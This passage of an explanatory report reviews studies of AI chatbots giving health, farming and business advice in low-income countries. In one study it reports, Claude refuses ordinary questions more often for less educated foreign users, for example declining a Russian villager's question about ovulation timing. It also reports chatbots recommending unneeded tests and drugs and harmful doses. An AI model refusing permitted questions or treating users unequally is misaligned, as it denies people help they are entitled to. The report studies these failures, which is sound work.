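Claude Opus did far worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else. GPT-4's score did not drop significantly with these biographies, but another set lowered it by two or three points for less educated users from every country tested. Llama 3's results are harder to interpret because its score fell by 21 points even for the educated American, so any biography seems to have disrupted it.

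Claude also refused to answer more often. Across the study's experiments, it declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. In one case it would not tell a man from a Russian village which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, and suggested talking about his interests instead. It answered the same question correctly for other users. In a health service, a refusal like this could matter more than losing a few points of accuracy.

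These results are a limited guide to real use for two reasons. The biographies are caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves at such length before asking a question. The researchers defend this approach by pointing to memory features, which let a chatbot store details about its users and use them in later conversations. Some of Claude's replies also suggest that it misread the task. In one, it wrote that its own schooling had covered only practical subjects, as though it were supposed to play the person in the biography. Part of the drop may therefore come from role-play rather than a lower standard of help.

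All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. In the closest recent work, *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) changed how a request was written and left out the biography. They took real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and an LLM judge rated the answers.

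Less fluent requests got worse answers. Fluency was scored on several components, each on a four-point scale. One extra point on a component raised the answer's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest to the highest score on the most influential component would add about 0.4 points, twice the gain that Zhou and colleagues associate with a model ten times as large.

The components that mattered most were mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, and content, meaning how relevant and detailed the request was, so part of the penalty may be for leaving out information. Grammar mattered less, and when the researchers compared requests with closely matched meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers. This is mildly reassuring for people who write non-standard English but make their meaning clear. However, every task involved writing, such as drafting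 or editing a text, so the study did not test whether a clumsily worded question about a sick child gets worse medical advice.

### Recording the whole consultation

Recording consultations is one way to avoid relying on health workers' incomplete written questions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record 800 consultations between community health workers and patients in two Rwandan districts. Software would transcribe each recording and translate it from Kinyarwanda into English. GPT-4 would then recommend whether to refer the patient to a health facility, list five possible diagnoses and propose a plan. The output would not influence the patient's care.

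The main question is whether GPT-4 makes better referral decisions than the health workers. Panels of three Rwandan general practitioners judge the right decision from the consultation transcript alone. A recording should capture much that a worker would not bother to type, but it misses a rash that the worker sees and does not mention, and anything the worker never asks about. Because the panel, like GPT-4, relies on the transcript, the main comparison cannot count such an omission as an error. A second comparison partly corrects for this by giving the panel the patient's condition after five or 14 days and any report from the health facility.

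The researchers planned for the model to have an advantage of 15 to 20 percentage points, based on the Rwandan benchmark, in which general practitioners were right about 73% of the time and the best model 92%. A recorded conversation, unlike the benchmark's screened questions, goes through speech recognition and machine translation before it reaches the model, so its advantage could well be smaller.

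Recruitment began in July 2025 and the researchers expected results late that year, but none appear to have come out. In mid-2026, PATH's *Large language models for health equity*, the web page of the programme behind the study, listed only the protocol and a press release.

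## Advice that assumes other diseases, prices and supplies

Even when a question reaches the model complete and in good English, the right answer may depend on local facts that the user did not think to mention. A nurse asking about a feverish child is unlikely to add how common malaria is in her district this month, which drugs the pharmacy has in stock or what the family can pay. A colleague in the same clinic would know these things, but a model without this information may give advice suited to a place with different diseases, prices or supplies.

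### How the disease rate changes a test result

Take an invented malaria test with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it is positive for 95% of people who have the disease, and 95% specificity, meaning that it is negative for 95% of people who do not. A feverish patient tests positive. The chance that she has malaria depends on how many patients like her have it. By Bayes' rule, that chance is

**(sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)]**

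The table shows this calculation for 1,000 patients in each of two clinics. The 30% rate is invented, and the 2.6% rate is the share of patients who tested positive for malaria in the Nigerian clinic study by Abaluck and colleagues.

| Per 1,000 patients | 30% have malaria | 2.6% have malaria |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.95 × 300 = 285 | 0.95 × 26 = 24.7 |
| False positives | 0.05 × 700 = 35 | 0.05 × 974 = 48.7 |
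| Positive results that are right | 285 ÷ 320 = 89% | 24.7 ÷ 73.4 = 34% |
| Negative results that are wrong | 15 ÷ 680 = 2.2% | 1.3 ÷ 926.6 = 0.1% |

"Treat everyone who tests positive" is good advice in the first clinic. In the second, about two-thirds of the people who take the drugs do not have malaria, and the health worker may stop looking for the real cause of their fever. A second positive result would raise the probability of malaria from 34% to 91% if the errors of the two tests were unrelated, but the same test may well repeat its error on the same person. A test with 99% specificity would also help, since 72% of positive results in the second clinic would then be correct.

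A language model can do this arithmetic easily. It is more likely to lack the disease rate, and a national figure may not be enough because malaria rates vary between districts and with the rains.

### Guidelines, drugs and budgets

National guidelines reflect some local conditions, such as which drugs still work. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tests medical models against Nigeria's malaria guidance, which requires health workers to confirm the infection before treating it and makes artemisinin-based combinations the first choice. The guidance prohibits chloroquine for falciparum malaria, the most dangerous form. In parts of Asia, chloroquine is still a standard treatment for another form, vivax malaria. A model trained on documents about both forms could recommend chloroquine where the guidance prohibits it.

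A patient may not be able to afford the care that a guideline recommends. An extra blood test is a small inconvenience for someone with good insurance, but someone who pays cash for it may have no money left for medication.

### Unneeded tests and drugs

The most detailed count of unneeded care comes from China. For *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained healthy people to play patients with asthma or unstable angina, a heart condition that causes chest pain, and had them consult ERNIE Bot 3.5, a free Chinese chatbot, between December 2023 and April 2024. In February 2025 the researchers repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care doctors in the city of Luohe. They compared all the advice with Chinese guidelines.

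| | Doctors | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 40 | 384 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one recommended drug | 10.0% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unneeded test | 35.0% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20.0% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Drugs per consultation | 0.7 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

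A chatbot sometimes suggested antibiotics or an expensive CT scan for a patient with asthma, according to Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare*.

The chatbots named at least six times as many drugs as the doctors did, which made them more likely to include both right and wrong ones. Si and colleagues found that the proportion of tests and drugs that were unnecessary was comparable for chatbots and doctors, so much of the excess comes from the length of the chatbots' lists. A clinician can shorten a long list, but a patient who takes it to a pharmacy may buy everything on it. The doctors' results were also poor enough that some patients might do better with the chatbot's list, even if they bought the unneeded items.

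The actors also told ERNIE Bot whether their household was rich or poor. It suggested an average of 2.9 tests and 3.7 drugs to the poorer patients, and 3.3 tests and 4.5 drugs to the wealthier ones. Some adjustment for income may be sensible, but the poorer patients' lists were still long. Si and colleagues point out that describing a patient's finances may be less direct than giving the model a budget, which researchers have rarely tried.

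A randomized trial at a public hospital in Sichuan shows that a chatbot's tendency to recommend tests can affect what doctors order. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen outpatients access to a chatbot before their appointments in June 2025. A start-up had built the chatbot on a general-purpose language model. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 58.2% of its replies. When the chatbot discussed a test, it recommended the test without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics.

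Only 17% of patients with access to the chatbot used it, but across everyone with access, the share of visits with a test rose by 2.7 percentage points, from about 23%, and the share with a prescription fell by 4.6 points, from about 87%. Total spending did not change detectably. The trial did not assess whether each test or drug was necessary. Fewer prescriptions may be welcome in China, where doctors often prescribe too much, but could do harm where patients get too few drugs.

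Other models showed the same preference for tests. Chen and colleagues gave the patients' opening messages to six of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 92% to 99% of mentions of tests were recommendations without caution, compared with 10% to 56% of mentions of drugs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a developer could be sued over a harmful drug but doesn't pay for an unnecessary scan. They argue that medical evidence alone would not make models differ so much in their caution about drugs. Fear of liability is a plausible explanation for drugs, but it explains less about tests, on which the models barely differed. A wrong drug can also hurt a patient more directly than a blood test, so a careful doctor with no fear of lawsuits might show some of the same preference.

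The two Chinese studies' findings match on tests but seem to conflict on drugs, probably because the chatbot had a different role in each. Si's actors consulted it in place of a doctor and continued through to a prescription, while the Sichuan patients were preparing to see a doctor.

In the Nigerian clinic study, the researchers wrote the prompt partly to discourage excessive laboratory testing. The model was GPT-4 (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). On-site doctors judged that the health workers' original plans contained 8.0 tests per 100 patients that were unlikely to be useful. After the workers read the model's comments, the number rose to 10.2, though it might have risen more without this prompt.

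Models can also recommend too little. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An LLM judge rated roughly a fifth of them as high-risk. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a harmful treatment or remedy in 25%, such as doses of prescription drugs without safeguards. In 44%, the answer failed to send the user to a professional or played down the problem. ChatGPT advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. A general instruction to recommend fewer tests could make such mistakes more common.

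### One fertilizer dose for many soils

Farm advisers faced a similar problem long before language models. They often recommended one fertilizer dose for a whole region, and *One Size Fits All?* (2021) notes that such advice has not achieved the potential yield gains in much of sub-Saharan Africa.

Suppose two rice farmers each apply two bags of fertilizer, as the regional advice recommends. One has poor soil, where a third bag would add 300 kg of rice. The other has richer soil, where the second bag adds only 50 kg. Moving one bag from the rich soil to the poor soil would raise their combined harvest by 250 kg without any more fertilizer. If a bag costs as much as 150 kg of rice, the farmer with richer soil also loses money on the second bag, which would be profitable only if it cost less than 50 kg of rice.

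*One Size Fits All?* reports a randomized trial in Nigeria of a mobile app that gives rice farmers personalized advice on nutrients. The app predates today's chatbots. Households that received only the advice raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%. Their total fertilizer use did not rise on average, which suggests that they used it better. The trial tested the app as a whole, so some of the gain could have come from getting any new advice, whether or not it fitted the plot.

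These gains are smaller than those claimed for newer tools. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that Virtual Agronomist, an AI service on WhatsApp that covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries, has increased yields 1.6 times and profits up to 4.7 times. It mentions no comparison group, and the profit figure is the best case. The 7% and 10% from the Nigerian trial are a better guide to what tailored advice can do, although they come from one crop in one country.

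### What an average return hides

Advice can fit the soil and current prices and still be wrong for a poor farmer, because harvests vary from year to year. Suppose a maize farmer in northern Nigeria can buy a full or half dose of fertilizer, and the harvest is good in seven years out of ten. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the amounts below are in naira.

| | Full dose | Half dose |
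|---|---|---|
| Cost | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Value of extra maize in a good year | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Value of extra maize in a bad year | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Average profit | 0.7 × 40,000 − 0.3 × 30,000 = 19,000 | 0.7 × 30,000 − 0.3 × 12,000 = 17,400 |
| Loss in a bad year | 30,000 | 12,000 |

An adviser who compares averages recommends the full dose. In a bad year, a farmer with 15,000 naira in savings could cover the loss from half a dose, but the loss from a full dose would force her to borrow, sell an animal or eat less. It seems sensible for her to give up an average of 1,600 naira a year to avoid that. A richer neighbour with identical soil could reasonably buy the full dose. If a chatbot gives only the recommended dose and the expected return, neither farmer can see that there is a choice.

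Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, are testing whether information about risk changes what farmers do. Their trial covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. Everyone can use an AI chatbot on Telegram in the local language. The researchers assigned 60 villages, with 420 households, to each of four groups:

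- **Single estimates:** the chatbot recommends a fertilizer dose and gives rainfall forecasts and guidance on returns, but does not describe how much harvests or prices might vary.
- **Risk information:** the chatbot also explains that variation, compares scenarios and adjusts its advice on profitability for risk.
- **Risk information and a video:** farmers also watch a short explanation of risk and of the questions they can ask.
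- **Risk information and a game:** farmers also choose fertilizer investments in a game with real payoffs, see how their choices turn out, and get encouragement to ask the chatbot about the odds.

No results are available yet. The researchers registered the trial in June 2026, and it runs until the end of 2027. They will measure fertilizer investment, yields, farm income after costs, and farmers' trust in the advice. Average yields could fall even if the advice helps, because farmers who understand the risk might buy less fertilizer and harvest less, yet be better protected in a bad year. The chatbot requires an Android phone, so the trial may miss some of the farmers who could least afford a loss.

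### Telling the model about local conditions

The simplest fix is to describe the setting in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Otis and colleagues did this for their Kenyan business assistant. Without it, GPT-4 might answer a question about raising money by suggesting venture capital, which is irrelevant to a small shop. The system prompt steered it towards family, friends and a *chama*, an informal savings group.

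The instructions make the advice more suitable for a typical Kenyan business, but they can't supply facts about a particular one. The milk seller, for example, still got advice that depended on finding a reliable supplier. The trial tested the assistant as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the instructions helped.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used a more detailed prompt for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions. The prompt gave GPT-4o information about the clinics, a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of when to raise an alert (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The tool still asked for tests that the clinics could not do and for patient history that they did not routinely collect, until feedback from clinicians in early 2025 helped Penda correct this.

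Before that, Penda's staff reviewed 100 answers from an earlier version, partly to judge whether they suited local conditions. They rated 85 above neutral and none as unsafe. In the later study, doctors who read the records found that clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors than colleagues without it. But that comparison, like the Kenyan business trial, tested the whole tool. To measure what local instructions add, researchers would have to give two groups of users the same model but include the instructions for only one group. The northern Nigerian trial does something close to this for information about risk.

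Penda's experience also suggests that some local rules can be applied without a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it added fixed decision trees to its record system to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that guideline adherence rose from a national baseline of 40% to more than 90% within a year. Other quality improvements happened at the same time, so the reminders may not explain the whole increase. The reminders also covered few of the situations clinicians meet, which is why Penda turned to language models.

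### Looking up local guidelines

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model. The farming services in Kenya and Bihar used retrieval to find vetted planting advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes retrieval from collections of formal guidelines, or further training on them, as the usual way to give a chatbot medical knowledge.

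Retrieval can supply a rule that the model never learned or has confused with another country's. It is easier to update than the model, since developers only have to replace a document. But it works only if the collection is current and the search finds the right passage. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, includes a version in which the model is given the relevant rule. The paper calls this the best case, because the correct answer was written from the supplied passage. On 37 questions, the passage contains part of that answer word for word. When a nurse asks a question, a real service has to find the passage itself, so a good score in this version could overstate how well the service would do.

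One of the same benchmark's official answers, on rheumatic fever, was out of date before the first test. Of 28 model answers to that question, 19 matched the current guideline and so disagreed with the official answer. A retrieval system that held only the old guideline could have made those 19 answers worse. A health ministry with few staff may find it harder to keep its document collection current than to build it.

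A guideline can also be current and correct but conflict with what patients expect. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* notes that Indian children often receive antidiarrhoeal drugs unnecessarily. A parent who is used to getting these drugs might distrust a chatbot that advises against them. The study therefore compares patients' preferences for a chatbot that follows the guidelines and one that recommends the treatment patients expect.

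### Checking whether users can follow the advice

Reviewers can also check whether users could afford the recommended items and buy them nearby. FarmerChat, a farming assistant from the nonprofit Digital Green, is going through such a review in India and Kenya. According to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, evaluators assess whether its answers are technically accurate and reflect farmers' budgets, access to supplies and available labour. The official results are still to come, but early observations suggest that farmers engage most with advice specific to their crop's growth stage, the local weather or generally available supplies.

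Farmers sometimes cannot get the exact product FarmerChat recommends, such as a particular brand of fertilizer. An answer that named the nutrients the crop needs and gave a cheaper alternative would be more useful. The reviewer who approves that answer still cannot know what the village shop will have in stock months later.

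## Choosing among suggestions in a trial with Kenyan business owners

Even advice that suits a country's climate, prices and shops can leave the user with a choice. The milk seller's assistant suggested five kinds of product to add, and the seller had to pick one. The seller was in a trial run by Otis, Clarke, Delecourt, Holtz and Koning, which is the main evidence on how businesses fare when their owners choose from lists like this.

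### How the trial worked

The researchers began recruiting owners in May 2023 and surveyed them three times before the trial started. They dropped anyone who missed a survey, failed basic attention checks or turned out not to run a business. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the remaining 640 owners the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and followed both groups for about two months.

The assistant was set up to answer each question with three to five numbered suggestions. The appendix by Otis and colleagues describes a short introduction that warned owners some advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow. It also told them to describe their situation in detail. A sugarcane farmer, for example, should mention the size of the plot and the drought.

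The other half got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The researchers intended these as a placebo, because if only one group had received help, its members might have reported higher profits just to please the people who gave it. The guides could reasonably be expected to do little, since Mehmood (2024) had found that business training by text message in Kenya drew low engagement and had no lasting effect. In the trial itself, only one of the 640 owners mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business.

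Before the trial, however, 38% of the comparison group already used ChatGPT at least once a week, as did 34% of the owners who got the assistant. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% of participants had never used generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix figures. The trial therefore measures what a tailored assistant adds for owners, many of whom could already ask a chatbot.

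In each survey, owners reported their sales and profits for the past seven days and the past 30 days. The researchers expressed each of the four figures in standard deviations of the comparison group and combined them into one index, which is less noisy than any single figure. They also capped the most extreme values so that a few very large businesses would not dominate the result. Of the 640 owners, 97% completed all four surveys after the trial began.

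### Two halves that nearly cancel out

The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare owners by how well their businesses were doing before they got the assistant. Low performers were below the median on the index, and high performers were above it. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, and high performers may have done over 15% better. The two effects differ by more than 0.20 standard deviations.

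A 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues gives the estimates in standard deviations. The last row of the table comes from the published appendix. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. The p-values in the table are corrected for the number of effects tested.

| | All owners | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the 2024 draft (SD) | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
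| 95% confidence interval | −0.06 to 0.16 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| p-value in the published version | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Each group is half of the sample, so the average effect is

**0.5 × (−0.09) + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.05**

The percentages cannot be averaged in the same way, because each is relative to its own group. High performers have larger businesses, so 15% of their profit is more shillings than 10% of a low performer's.

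The loss of nearly 10% is measured against similar owners without the assistant, not against the low performers' own earlier profits.

Even the small positive average depends on how the researchers treated the largest businesses. In the 2024 draft, the average fell to −0.01 SD when they capped values at the 95th percentile instead of the 99th.

### Looking for the cause in the messages

The two groups could have asked different questions, received different answers or done different things with them. The researchers had every message, so they could check each possibility. The appendix gives these figures for the owners who asked the assistant something:

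| | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 144 | 137 |
| Messages sent: average | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Messages sent: median | 9 | 8 |
| Words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Suggestions received: average | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Suggestions received: median | 15 | 15 |

Low performers did use the assistant. Owners in both groups asked about similar topics, such as new business ideas, farming, debts and finding customers. They received an average of about 24 suggestions each, though a few heavy users raised the figure.

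For a finer comparison, the researchers converted each owner's messages into 3,072 numbers that represent their meaning. They trained a classifier to tell low performers from high performers using most of the owners, then tested it on the rest. In the 2024 draft, the classifier was right 49.2% of the time when it used the owners' questions and 48.2% when it used the assistant's answers. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time.

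This rules out an obvious difference but not a subtle one. The 95% interval for the questions runs from 42% to 58%, so a classifier that did somewhat better than chance would also fit the data. Merging all of an owner's messages could also hide one important question among a dozen routine ones. For the published version, the researchers averaged over 100 random splits of the data, which should make the test more stable. They still found no sign that the questions or answers explained the result.

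Both low and high performers seem to have acted on the advice. In surveys during the trial, owners described any new products, services or strategies. A word that appeared in the assistant's answers to an owner was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's description, after controlling for the words in the owner's questions. The difference was 2.6 points for low performers and 3.4 for high performers.

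The groups differed more in what they changed. The researchers searched the descriptions for words that suggest discounts or advertising, and for mentions of the assistant. The figures for owners with the assistant are adjusted for description length.

| Share of descriptions that mention | Low performers without it | Low performers with it | High performers without it | High performers with it |
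|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| The assistant | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

The assistant raised low performers' mentions of discounts and advertising by 12 percentage points. Mentions fell slightly among high performers, but that drop could easily be due to chance. High performers with the assistant used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests they made more specific changes. One found another source of power to use during blackouts, and the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories. A car wash introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

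The researchers conclude that both groups got a similar mix of good and bad ideas, and that high performers were better at choosing and carrying out the good ones. Cutting prices is easy, but it lowers profit unless it brings in enough new customers, and advertising costs money even if no one responds.

### The explanation the researchers dropped

Otis and colleagues first argued, in a February 2024 draft, that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. A shop losing customers to a cheaper rival may be beyond any adviser's help, while a busy cereal shop that wants to expand has several good options.

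The researchers measured difficulty by comparing the meaning of each question with that of two reference questions, one about a business in serious trouble and one about a business with few problems. High performers' questions were 0.22 SD less focused on serious problems than low performers' questions, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.04. The draft called this weak evidence, yet its abstract presented harder questions as the reason for the losses. An abstract for a talk at the SIE Workshop made the claim more strongly, describing low performers' tasks as "much more challenging".

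The later 2024 draft reports no meaningful differences in the questions and instead explains the results by the owners' choices. Both drafts used the same logs, so the change shows how much freedom researchers have in analysing text after a trial has ended. The classifier's failure does not fully refute the earlier account, because the classifier could miss a modest difference in difficulty.

### A small model of choosing

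An invented example shows how the same list of suggestions can help one owner and hurt another. A quarter of the suggestions are good and would raise profit by 20%. The rest are bad and would lower it by 20%. An owner reads down a long list and adopts the first suggestion that looks good. Let j be the chance that the owner judges any one suggestion correctly. The chance that the adopted suggestion really is good is

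**0.25 × j ÷ [0.25 × j + 0.75 × (1 − j)]**

This is the same calculation as for the malaria test, with good suggestions in place of infected patients and the owner's judgement in place of the test. If an owner judges suggestions correctly 90% of the time, only 75% of the ones they accept are good, because most suggestions are bad. The average effect on profit is then 0.75 × 20% − 0.25 × 20%, or 10%.

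| Suggestions judged correctly | Chance of adopting a good one | Effect on profit | Effect if half the suggestions are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 25% | −10% | 0% |
| 75% | 50% | 0% | +10% |
| 90% | 75% | +10% | +16% |

If half of the owners judge no better than a coin toss and the other half are right 90% of the time, the average effect is zero.

The last column shows what might happen if the language model gave fewer bad suggestions. Owners who guess no longer lose money, but those with good judgement gain too, and the gap between them shrinks only from 20 percentage points to 16. A developer who wants to close the gap would also have to help owners choose, for example by recommending one option and explaining when it would be a mistake.

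In this model, even an owner with good judgement can lose money if bad suggestions are costly enough. An owner who is right 75% of the time breaks even when a bad suggestion costs 20% of profit. If it costs 40%, the same owner loses 10% on average (0.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 40%). A shop with thin margins and no savings could easily be in this position, since one failed purchase leaves it no money for the next week's stock.

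### How well the evidence supports the claim about judgement

The loss among low performers is much better supported than the gain among high performers. The interval for the loss excludes zero, and the loss remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The interval for the gain in the 2024 draft runs from a trivial loss to a gain of 0.38 SD. Successful businesses vary a great deal in size, which makes any effect on them hard to measure. The assistant probably hurt weaker businesses and may have helped stronger ones.

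The estimates also changed between versions. The difference between the two groups' effects was 0.27 SD in the 2024 draft, nearly 0.25 SD in an intermediate draft by Otis and colleagues, and "over 0.20" in the published paper. The gain for high performers was just over 20% in the talk abstract and ended at just over 15%. The direction stayed the same, and the researchers had planned this comparison before the results came in. They had also planned to check for differences by gender and earlier ChatGPT use, and found none that they could distinguish from chance.

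The evidence for why the effects differed is weaker than the evidence that they did. The researchers describe the text analysis as exploratory. Without the assistant, high performers mentioned discounts and advertising more often than low performers (55% versus 41%). With the assistant, low performers mentioned them about as often as high performers did without it. Discounts and advertising therefore cannot be bad for businesses in general. They might still be bad for these particular businesses, or low performers might have carried them out badly, but word counts cannot show either.

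The word search is also crude. It looks for "free", "discount", "advert" and any word containing "offer" or "reduc", so it would count one owner's "offering after sales service" and another's plan to reduce debts. Such mistakes should affect owners with and without the assistant about equally, so they probably do not explain the 12-point increase, but they make it hard to say what the increase consists of.

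Access to the assistant was random, but owners chose which suggestions to follow, so the trial does not compare similar owners who were randomly steered towards or away from a discount. Low performers could also have lost money through changes that the word search did not cover. The surveys also asked about management practices, use of time, technology and innovation, but the assistant had no consistent effect on any of them. The researchers suggest this is because owners sought help with such different things.

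The trial also cannot separate judgement from circumstances. Low performers may differ in which suggestions they adopt (c in the formula for the real effect) or in what each suggestion is worth to them (v). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, the researchers note that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. They acknowledge in the 2024 draft that it is unclear whether better choices could be taught or whether the losses stem from deeper differences in skill.

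If the problem is judgement, a developer might fix it by giving owners training, checklists or a human coach. If weaker businesses cannot afford a failed experiment, the assistant should suggest cheaper experiments.

The median participant was 26, had run a business for one year and held a college degree, so "low performer" means below the median in a young and well-educated sample. An older trader with little schooling might find it harder to screen the suggestions, or might do better because she has learned over twenty years in the same market which ideas fail.

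### Why weaker office workers gained most

Earlier studies had led people to expect the opposite. The February 2024 draft cites experiments in writing, programming, consulting and customer support, and in all of them weaker workers gained more from AI than stronger ones. Average effects in this literature reached about 0.40 SD, well above the top of the Kenyan trial's interval.

The researchers attribute the earlier studies' results to their narrow tasks. A support agent who receives a good draft reply can send it almost unchanged, which takes little judgement, so the people who would have done worst alone gain the most. If the draft is worth 80 points out of 100, a new agent who would have written a 50-point reply gains 30 points, while an expert who would have written a 75-point reply gains five.

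A shop owner who uses a language model for advice still has to decide which problem to ask about, pick a suggestion, pay for it and carry it out. Weaker owners may lack the skills each step requires. The researchers wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that AI "amplifies the role of human judgment" when problems are broad and vague.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but it came after the results, and the studies differ in more than the breadth of the task. The office workers mostly had employers, training and a steady wage, and a bad memo would not have cost them their savings. The earlier studies also measured the speed and quality of work, while the Kenyan trial measured income.

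Newer evidence from programming suggests that the pattern can reverse within one profession. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) tracked AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6%. Experienced developers seemed to benefit most. This roughly fits the Kenyan researchers' account, because developers at work choose what to build and which of the AI's code to keep, whereas in an experiment the researcher sets the task. The study is observational, though, so experienced developers might have raised their output for other reasons.

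Students' gains from AI tutors may also depend on what they already know, and a trial in Sierra Leone tests this more directly.

### Whether newer models would do better

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably give better business advice. It might account for a kiosk's lack of a refrigerator, or ask before suggesting yoghurt. But owners had to choose among suggestions partly because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to offer three to five strategies each time, and a newer model under the same instructions would still leave them with that choice. The instructions also told GPT-4 to learn about the business first, but when the milk seller asked about new products, it immediately gave a list.

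Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with a newer model. The closest attempt is in Kampala, where Anderson and colleagues (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, 2026) have randomly assigned half of a group of entrepreneurs to receive a customized language model. The model is meant to help them understand their customers and stimulate demand, and several rounds of surveys will measure their business practices and performance. Discounts and advertising are obvious ways to stimulate demand, so the trial could show whether a newer assistant gives weaker owners better ideas than these, but only if the researchers report results separately by baseline performance.

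A trial in Tanzania may reach people less like those in the Kenyan sample. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) describes the trial, which includes people in work such as food vending and handicrafts and is due to run until the end of December 2026. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes giving a ChatGPT-based chatbot to 832 cash grant recipients in rural Rwanda. They asked it for business advice but soon moved on to matters such as family conflicts. The account describes how they used the chatbot but doesn't report whether their incomes rose.

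Other researchers are testing whether teaching people to use AI improves the results. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) registers a trial of a short online course on generative AI and basic business practices such as marketing and tracking stock. Its listed end date was October 2026, and no results appear to be out. J-PAL's *AI for social good*, an overview from a research network that specializes in randomized trials, mentions early results from small and medium-sized Czech firms. Profits grew at firms whose workers had been trained to use AI, compared with similar firms. But Czech firms with employees to train are very different from a Kenyan milk seller's business, and a positive average could again hide losses among the weakest businesses.

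Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that the assistant costs only a few dollars per participant and is "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably benefit the overwhelming majority. He points to some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East suggests other changes, such as giving the assistant the owner's accounts and having it warn about tactics that destroy margins. The owners in Kenya had already received a general warning to choose carefully, so a useful warning would probably have to be more specific, for example by stating how many extra litres the milk seller must sell to make up for a price cut.

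## Accepting wrong advice and ignoring good advice

The Kenyan business owners had to sort good suggestions from bad on their own. In clinics, a trained health worker reads the model's advice before it affects a patient, but the worker is a safeguard only if they follow good advice more often than bad. A nurse who follows half of all suggestions regardless of quality halves both the harm from the bad ones and the benefit from the good ones.

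Two error rates measure how well such a check works:

- **Accepting wrong advice:** the share of bad suggestions that the user follows.
- **Ignoring good advice:** the share of good suggestions that the user doesn't follow.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement should have rejected it, makes people accept wrong advice more often. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on a related error, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. False alarms, by contrast, often lead people to stop using a tool.

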